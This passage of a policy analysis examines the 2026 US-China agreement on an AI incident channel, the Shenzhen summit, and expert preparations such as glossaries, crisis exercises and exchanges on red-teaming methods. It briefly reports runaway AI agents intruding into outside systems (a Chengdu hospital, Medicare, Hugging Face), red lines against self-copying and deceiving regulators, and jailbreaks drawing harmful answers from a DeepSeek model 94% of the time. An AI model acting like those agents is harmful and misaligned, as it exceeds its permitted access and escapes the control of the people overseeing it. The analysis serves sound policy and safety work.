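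On 16 November the Commerce Department limited Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The restrictions apply when a Chinese organisation rents computing power without buying the hardware, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. When Daily Sabah reported that the channel was not operating, it still described tighter restrictions as a prospect, so something other than these rules had already held the channel up. The rules did not stop the summit either. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the mood as upbeat.

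### Bessent's claim about military decisions

The only source for the most striking AI result from Shenzhen is one official, Bessent. He told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

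The Chinese accounts are vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The Foreign Ministry's account used similar language and did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. A general commitment to human control is consistent with what Bessent described but could also mean much less.

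Bessent's two phrases also set different rules. If humans must take part in any military decision, an officer would have to check even the software that sorts drone photographs. If the rule covers only major actions, an army could leave many other decisions to machines. Neither government has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike, a question the Czech report raises. By comparison, Biden and Xi's statement in Lima covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

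Later that week, Trump made a broader claim, telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety reasons and would work together on sensible rules, according to a Reuters report in UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. But at the Shenzhen summit he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied with the same general language about communication, risk and human control. None of these statements specified a phone number, a form or a start date for the incident channel.

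### Whether the November dialogue took place

The 27 November date comes from United Daily News, which reported that the two sides had formally confirmed it and that their teams had met in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. The paper did not name an official who had confirmed the date, and no other outlet seems to have reported it. On 24 November, a Caixin photo caption still said only that the dialogue was set for November.

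No English or Chinese news report found by early December says that the meeting took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result. By contrast, when officials discussed farm trade in Beijing that week, on 23 and 24 November, China's Commerce Ministry announced the talks the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). A week of silence after 27 November makes a high-level AI meeting unlikely, though technical staff could have met without an announcement.

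The South China Morning Post called the status of both the dialogue and the channel unclear. It also noted that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. In September, Bessent had told CNBC to expect talks there between senior officials.

It is too early to call the channel a failure, though. Trump and Xi agreed on a Board of Trade in May, and it first met six months later, on 13 November. Both governments care a great deal about trade, and George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips. If the AI channel also took six months, it would start in late March 2027.

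The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that sources described the summit as a good backdrop for a meeting between the two leaders. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* reports that Trump has since told Fox News that Xi will come and that they will meet there. On 4 December, Trump told reporters only that he expected China to be represented (Sputnik Türkiye, *Trump*, 2026). No AI session or signing in Miami has been announced.

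### How much Mythos explains

The best-supported explanation is that Mythos made the White House want a channel, and that trade talks and summits gave officials the occasion to agree on one. The agent incidents probably helped define the channel's purpose. Trump's confidence and a change of mind in Beijing may both have mattered, but the evidence for them is weaker.

Mythos is the explanation with the most direct support, because American officials named it as the reason for the discussions in May. The timing also fits. There had been no official AI meeting since Geneva, and the White House proposed a channel within weeks of the model's debut. Trump and Xi did not restart the AI talks when they met in Busan, South Korea, in the autumn of 2025, but they did at their next summit, after Mythos. Relations had also improved between the two summits, so the comparison suggests that Mythos mattered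 but can't separate its effect from that of better relations.

The evidence about Beijing is much weaker. The officials who described "shared alarm" to the Los Angeles Times were apparently American, and no Chinese official seems to have publicly named Mythos as a reason for the talks. Remler told the newspaper that the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", but that sounds more like fear of falling behind than fear of an accident. A Chinese official who saw Mythos as an American weapon would want access to it or a promise that Washington would not use it against China, and an incident channel provides neither.

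Two other facts limit how much Mythos can explain. Zhao Hai had already called for renewed official talks in January, so some influential people in Beijing were interested before the model appeared. Both governments also let arguments over scope and timing hold up the talks all summer, which would be odd if they were so alarmed in May. After Mythos, Trump and Xi took about five months to agree on an outline, roughly the time governments needed after Chernobyl to negotiate and sign a full convention.

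Evidence that the White House had put an AI channel on the summit agenda before April would seriously weaken this explanation. Such evidence could well exist, because governments plan state visits far in advance and look for things their leaders can announce.

### What the agent incidents added

The agent incidents cannot have started the process, because the American proposal came in May and the first disclosure came in July. They may still have influenced the result. In May, the senior official had left the channel's form open. By September, Bessent was talking about an "incident line", and according to Yeni Şafak, he later mentioned protocols for responding to uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible topic. The Australian government had learned of the Medicare intrusion only ten days before the New York talks.

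A few days before those talks, The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed the summit's open questions, including how to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. After the Hugging Face incident, negotiators had a real example to discuss, which would have been useful if Chinese officials still thought runaway AI was only a theoretical risk.

But emergencies were on the agenda before the summer. The Los Angeles Times described an emergency channel in May. Bessent's other possible topics in September, the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, were closer to the fears about Mythos. If a draft from May or June turns up containing the phrase "AI incidents", the agents will deserve much less credit.

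The failures that made news before the September agreement also came mostly from American laboratories. The best-known Chinese case came to light in October, when security researchers reported that a fleet of agents linked to Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and said the activity came from tests of other companies' models, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). In September, Beijing could therefore have expected most of the warnings to come from Washington. That would make the channel attractive to China even if Chinese officials were not worried about their own companies' agents.

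Chinese officials may have known more than the public did. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", so incidents may have occurred in China before October without becoming public.

### Trade talks and three summits

Trade diplomacy best explains why the agreement came in September. The separate AI negotiation planned in May made no progress over the summer, but officials agreed on a channel within a day or so once AI was part of the trade talks. Both American moves also came four days before a meeting of the two presidents. The senior official spoke before the Beijing summit, and Bessent met He before the Washington one.

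The two governments also wanted the Washington summit to go well. They were extending their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and arranging tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods in each direction. An AI channel gave them something new to announce without requiring either to give up a tariff or a chip rule. But officials did not describe the channel as part of a trade bargain, and the senior official's remark about Bessent explains only why he led the talks.

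Busan and Shenzhen do not fit this explanation well. Trump and Xi held a summit in Busan without reviving the AI talks. For Shenzhen, officials spent weeks preparing an AI framework that does not seem to have materialised. A summit gives officials a deadline, but apparently they also need a reason to care and enough time to work out the details, and only eight weeks separated Washington and Shenzhen.

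If the trade truce lapses in January and the AI talks continue, trade was probably just the setting in which the two governments made the agreement. If the talks stop too, the channel probably depended on good trade relations.

### Trump's confidence in an American lead

Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead of China "gives him more leeway" to approve AI discussions. Bessent's statement before New York fits this explanation, since he asserted American leadership and offered to discuss shared risks. After Shenzhen, he said China was probably many years behind in building its own chips.

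Trump himself sounded less relaxed in November. He told CBS News that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position". He seems to believe that the United States has a real lead and could lose it by slowing down. That worry hardly applies to an incident channel, so he did not need much confidence in the lead to accept one. Confidence would matter more for an agreement that limited American models, which neither government has proposed.

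The timing does not help much either, because the United States was also ahead in 2025, when the administration showed no interest in talks. Perhaps Mythos made Trump more confident, as it was an American model that Chinese companies could not match. But Mythos would then explain both the fear and the confidence, and only a record of the White House's discussions could distinguish their effects. Chan's account would look wrong if advisers turned out to have persuaded Trump to talk by warning him that China was catching up.

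### Whether Beijing changed its mind

Xi said in the summer of 2026 that AI should be "always under human control" and called for more "early warning and emergency response systems", which an incident channel would fit well. He said this after the Beijing summit, so his remarks cannot show that a change of mind led to the May agreement. Xi and Wang Yi had reportedly already favoured an emergency channel in 2023. If anyone changed their mind, it may have been the ministries below them, whose representatives in Geneva had dismissed the idea of runaway AI.

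Some Chinese experts now discuss AI incidents in much more practical terms. At a Hong Kong forum reported in early December, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting. According to The Free Press Journal, he wanted the two governments to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones each must report. At the same event, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed broad restrictions. The two positions are compatible, so Beijing could have accepted the channel without giving up any of its older views.

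One of those views, which China had already put forward in Geneva, is that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. On 28 September 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, while again advocating a central role for the UN. Trump opposes "globalist regulation", so Washington was very unlikely to accept a central UN role, and a bilateral arrangement was probably the only option. Beijing could accept one and keep arguing for the UN elsewhere.

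The best evidence of what brought about the agreement would be a Chinese record showing when the Foreign Ministry, the Cyberspace Administration or He Lifeng's team first supported an incident channel. If that support began in 2025, it would mean that Beijing had been waiting for Washington. If it began only after April 2026, Mythos probably mattered in both capitals. If it began in August, the agents would have mattered more than the American timeline suggests.

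## What can be prepared before a crisis

Between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, officials had eight weeks to turn an outline into a working channel and apparently did not manage it. They still needed a definition of an incident, a message format and people to staff each end. Experts outside government can draft much of this in advance, and some have been working on it since 2019. If they finish before the next alarming event, officials could adopt a draft while the policy window is open.

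It is hard to tell whether any of this work influenced the official texts, because experts and officials can have the same idea independently. If an expert text was published before an official one, that shows only that influence was possible. Good evidence of influence would be an official naming the source, or distinctive wording that appears first in an expert text and later in an official one.

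### Shared terms and lists of risks

In April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* announced that the Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua would publish a glossary of AI terms in stages. The first terms appeared too late for those talks.

China Daily reports that Colin Kahl described the result as a shared glossary, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that the American and Chinese teams had not finalised an agreed version. The Chinese team, for instance, was developing a concept of "meaningful human control" that the American terminology lacked. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the work helped the teams "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". Mapping these differences helps a translator, but a notification threshold needs a single definition that both governments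 apply.

The glossary has had no visible influence on the official texts. In September 2026 the two governments could not agree whether to call their subject AI or super intelligence.

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has a better claim to have influenced the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. At an event two months after Lima, Brookings (2025) said that the Track 2 teams had already agreed on this principle and that it was proud to see Biden and Xi endorse it. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* also lists the principle among the dialogue's main results. Both claims come from an organiser, and they show only that the Track 2 agreement came first. Sullivan credits the sentence to official negotiation. If the Track 2 teams did help, they probably did so in Beijing, where Tsinghua's experts could have told officials that the American proposal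 was not a trap. A Chinese official's account of the negotiations could settle the question, but none seems to be public.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China, the United States and other countries, have focused on the most extreme dangers. Their 2023 statement, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 statement from the dialogues, issued in Beijing, set "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators. Neither the spending target nor the red lines appear in the Lima statement or the September accounts.

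In a 2024 Lawfare article, Ruhl quotes the Beijing statement while arguing for an AI incidents hotline. But Xi and Wang Yi had reportedly favoured an emergency channel in 2023, before either text existed, so the governments cannot have got the idea from either.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Its 2023 survey of AI safety in China was one of the two sources Siddiqui and colleagues used to collect government documents.

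At forums in Shanghai and Beijing in the spring of 2026, Kelly and colleagues presented a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, based on intelligence agencies' practice. Xi's call that summer for early warning systems was not necessarily a response. Elmgren and Koh note that he has made such calls repeatedly, and that China's 2025 national emergency plan already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

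### Which topics suit both sides

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics on which the two countries already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and legal scholars. Researchers read each document in its original language and tagged 430 passages by the AI risk or governance method each discussed. Two authors then separately graded how much the countries agreed on each topic and settled any differences between their grades by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it agreed in part but with important differences, and "weak" that it mostly differed.

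| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
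| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement is on ordinary product safety, which matters least in an emergency. Incident notification is not a separate category. The closest is probably disclosure of information, which was graded weak.

The grade for dangerous capabilities hides a difference in how the two countries view the danger. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much AI adds to a person's ability to build a chemical or biological weapon. A Chinese state-linked testing body classed hazardous chemicals under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. A Chinese official who thinks of the danger as prohibited content may not see why it calls for an urgent message to Washington.

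The study did not measure how consistently the researchers tagged passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded. Chinese policy has also changed. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), a framework published in September 2025 warned that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop and could copy itself beyond human control. The two countries may therefore agree more on dangerous capabilities now than they did in the 2024 documents. The study also cautions that the topics on which the countries agree are not necessarily the most valuable to discuss.

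Kimmel used some of the study's topics in a small poll that rated value as well as feasibility. Seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and six Track 2 or AI safety experts rated 12 topics. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The experts were more hopeful about almost every topic. The 13 participants were recruited mostly through one diplomat's contacts and cannot represent either community, but the gap makes sense because the former officials had watched official talks fail.

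The topics with the best combined scores included weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors. Siddiqui and colleagues had also recommended that the governments discuss how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors, and Tsinghua CISS calls misuse by such groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent announced talks on a "protocol" for this purpose. There is no sign that he got the idea from the study. It is an obvious fear, and the alarm over Mythos gave him a more immediate reason.

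### Rehearsing an incident

A definition or form that seems sensible may fail when tired people have to use it, and a crisis exercise is an easy way to test it beforehand. In an exercise based on the Chengdu case, the American team would see only the company's logs and the Chinese team only the hospital's, and they would have to communicate through the draft form. At 5 a.m. in the scenario, the organisers would tell the American team that the agent had also entered a clinic in Chongqing.

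The organisers would time each reply and note whether the Chinese team searched the server before deciding whether to believe the explanation. Before and after every message, they would also ask each player how likely an attack seemed. They could estimate how much the removal instructions add to a warning's credibility by repeating the exercise with new players and a form without those instructions. The earlier figures for this were invented, so even rough measurements would be an improvement.

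Track 2 teams could run an exercise now and give both governments the results. An official exercise would need named staff at each end. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly holds exercises for the nuclear accident convention, and some test little more than whether each country's contact point receives and answers a message. A similar test for AI would take about an hour, but the published terms of the September agreement do not mention exercises.

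Exercises are much worse at testing political will than at testing procedures. Retired officials playing a game know that nobody will punish them for picking up the phone. In 2023 the Defense Telephone Link failed because Beijing chose not to talk, and practice with a form would not have changed that.

### Exchanges on how to test models

The day before the Beijing summit, Singer (2026) proposed in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two governments discuss how to test models for extreme risks. Knight and Singer had described the idea in more detail in *Foreign Affairs* in April. They proposed that the two countries share how to run tests but withhold the tests' contents and results.

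U.S. and Chinese officials could compare ways of organising a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. They could also discuss when AI models can replace human testers and how to test an agent that browses the web. They would not reveal which prompts worked. In another kind of test, people with varying expertise attempt a harmless version of a dangerous laboratory task, some with an AI model's help and some with only the published literature. The two countries could compare their safety rules for these tests and their harmless substitutes for dangerous materials, without explaining how experts get the most help from a model.

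The United States has its own interest in making Chinese models safer, because people anywhere can download many of them. Knight and Singer cite U.S. government research in which common methods of bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American models. The DeepSeek model dates from May 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. China also has its own safety research to share. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in seven risk areas and found biological and chemical risks in most of them.

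There is a precedent for helping a rival with safety. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. The devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

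AI tests are hard to separate from the systems they examine, so sharing them could help a rival build stronger systems. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and the same techniques can improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple prompt and is now part of the built-in instructions of some models. A good test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on shared procedures.

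Knight and Singer's limits would prevent the most sensitive techniques from being shared. The exchange would still give the other country's developers some help, since a developer can learn a lot from a good account of how to run a red team. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts this and suggests that a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

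That comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the two percentages measure different things. If a Chinese model had a 4% chance of causing a serious accident abroad in a given year, making it 25% safer would reduce the chance to 3%. Whether that one percentage point is worth a 2% gain in a rival's capability depends on how bad the accident would be and what the rival would do with the gain. Nobody can measure these quantities well. Sheehan's test is most useful when the safety benefit is large and the help to a developer is obviously small. In doubtful cases, he would limit the talks to general approaches. Singer wants Washington to consult American developers so that officials do not give away secrets by mistake.

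The objection hardly applies to an incident channel. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told what about one. Such an agreement would mostly consist of things both sides already know.

Bessent expects the official dialogue to cover testing before release, which is close to what Singer proposed. The similarity is probably a coincidence, or at most the result of officials and experts drawing on the same practice. American agencies were already testing models at home, and the September accounts mention only "risks and benefits".

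### Communications that survive a crisis

CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in California, promotes a secure communications system that would let leaders of nuclear-armed states keep communicating if their usual links failed in a crisis. For AI incidents, this would matter most if a runaway agent had disabled the networks that would otherwise carry the warning.

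In *China*, an interview for the project with Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, Mishra (2024) says some of the strongest resistance to multilateral crisis links comes from a lack of political will. Zhao says China prefers bilateral channels for serious private messages and uses multilateral forums more for publicity. He also cites reports that messages on China's defence hotlines go first to a telecommunications office in the leadership compound, which decides which military body should receive them. A more robust link would still deliver messages to that office first.

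The September channel is bilateral, and its published terms contain no technical design, so there is no sign that CATALINK influenced it. Part of CATALINK's work could still be useful, because engineers could prepare a backup route for officials to add later.

### Whether officials pay any attention

Unofficial talks don't always lead to official ones. In 2025, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued, but the two governments held no AI talks. Sullivan, who values Track 2 work, writes that there is "no substitute" for direct contact between governments. None of the preparations described here has a documented effect on the wording of an official U.S.-China agreement on AI.

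Unofficial talks have influenced official action at least once, when Track 2 participants passed on the fears in Beijing that Milley's 2020 call then addressed. They had information that officials urgently needed, and they knew whom to tell. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds from the case of permissive action links that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

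Unofficial talks can change what officials know, but they probably cannot make a reluctant government want a channel. The drafts they produce take few resources to write, and most will never be used, but they would give a government that suddenly wants an agreement a text to start from.

Several proposals would bring the experts closer to officials. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) suggests a joint Track 1.5 committee to write and update guidelines for testing dangerous autonomous behaviour. Kimmel wants Washington to ask for public comments before the talks, as it did for the Board of Trade. Politicians can also invite experts themselves. On 29 April 2026, the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a Capitol Hill panel by video at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails two weeks later, but the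 timing alone does not show that the panel contributed to this.

### Whether to start with a link or with wider talks

People who favour preparation disagree about what to finish first. Elmgren and Koh want a narrow, voluntary link for incidents as soon as possible. Their best argument is that an accident could happen next month, while good domestic reporting systems may take years to build. A link that only carries messages commits neither government to anything and gives neither an advantage, so there is little to bargain over. The glossary supports their case, because waiting for experts to agree on terms would have taken almost five years for the first ones alone, and even those were parallel definitions.

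Sheehan makes the best case for a wider dialogue. American officials cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but over many meetings each side can tell whether the other has thought hard about the problem. This gives each government confidence in the other's understanding, even if it still distrusts the other's intentions. In the Chengdu case, a Chinese official who knew how American companies run and monitor their agents could judge whether the company's explanation was plausible, while an official without that background might take it for a cover story.

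Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that notification only helps after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two sides to begin discussing how to slow AI development. Both governments rejected a slowdown that month, which illustrates the risk of tying a modest channel to a much larger argument.

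Supporters of a narrow link can reply to Sheehan that it would also build understanding if officials used it for routine exchanges about minor incidents. Officials would learn from real cases, and regular use would keep the link in working order. Sheehan's supporters can answer that a few technical messages are a poor substitute for long discussions, and that officials who barely know each other may stop replying when relations turn bad. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of IST, calls for a "habit of talking" between the two capitals. Either approach could create that habit if the meetings actually took place.

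Tong Zhao would start with general principles instead. He told Mishra in June 2024 that Chinese leaders might accept a principle such as keeping AI out of decisions to authorise nuclear use, and that this could encourage their officials to discuss the details. Five months later, Xi accepted a very similar principle in Lima. Negotiators had been working on it since before the interview, so Zhao predicted Xi's acceptance but did not cause it. His suggestion that detailed discussions could follow has held up less well. In May 2026, 18 months after Lima, CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, was still urging the governments to move their nuclear AI talks to the working level.

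The September agreement includes both a channel and a dialogue, and the channel seems the better first use of scarce staff and time. A basic version needs only contacts, a short form and a provisional definition, and drafts of the form and definition already exist. The hospital in Chengdu could remove a harmful program without anyone in Beijing understanding American AI policy. But if exercises showed that duty officers often mistook an honest warning for a trick, the case for starting with the dialogue would be much stronger.
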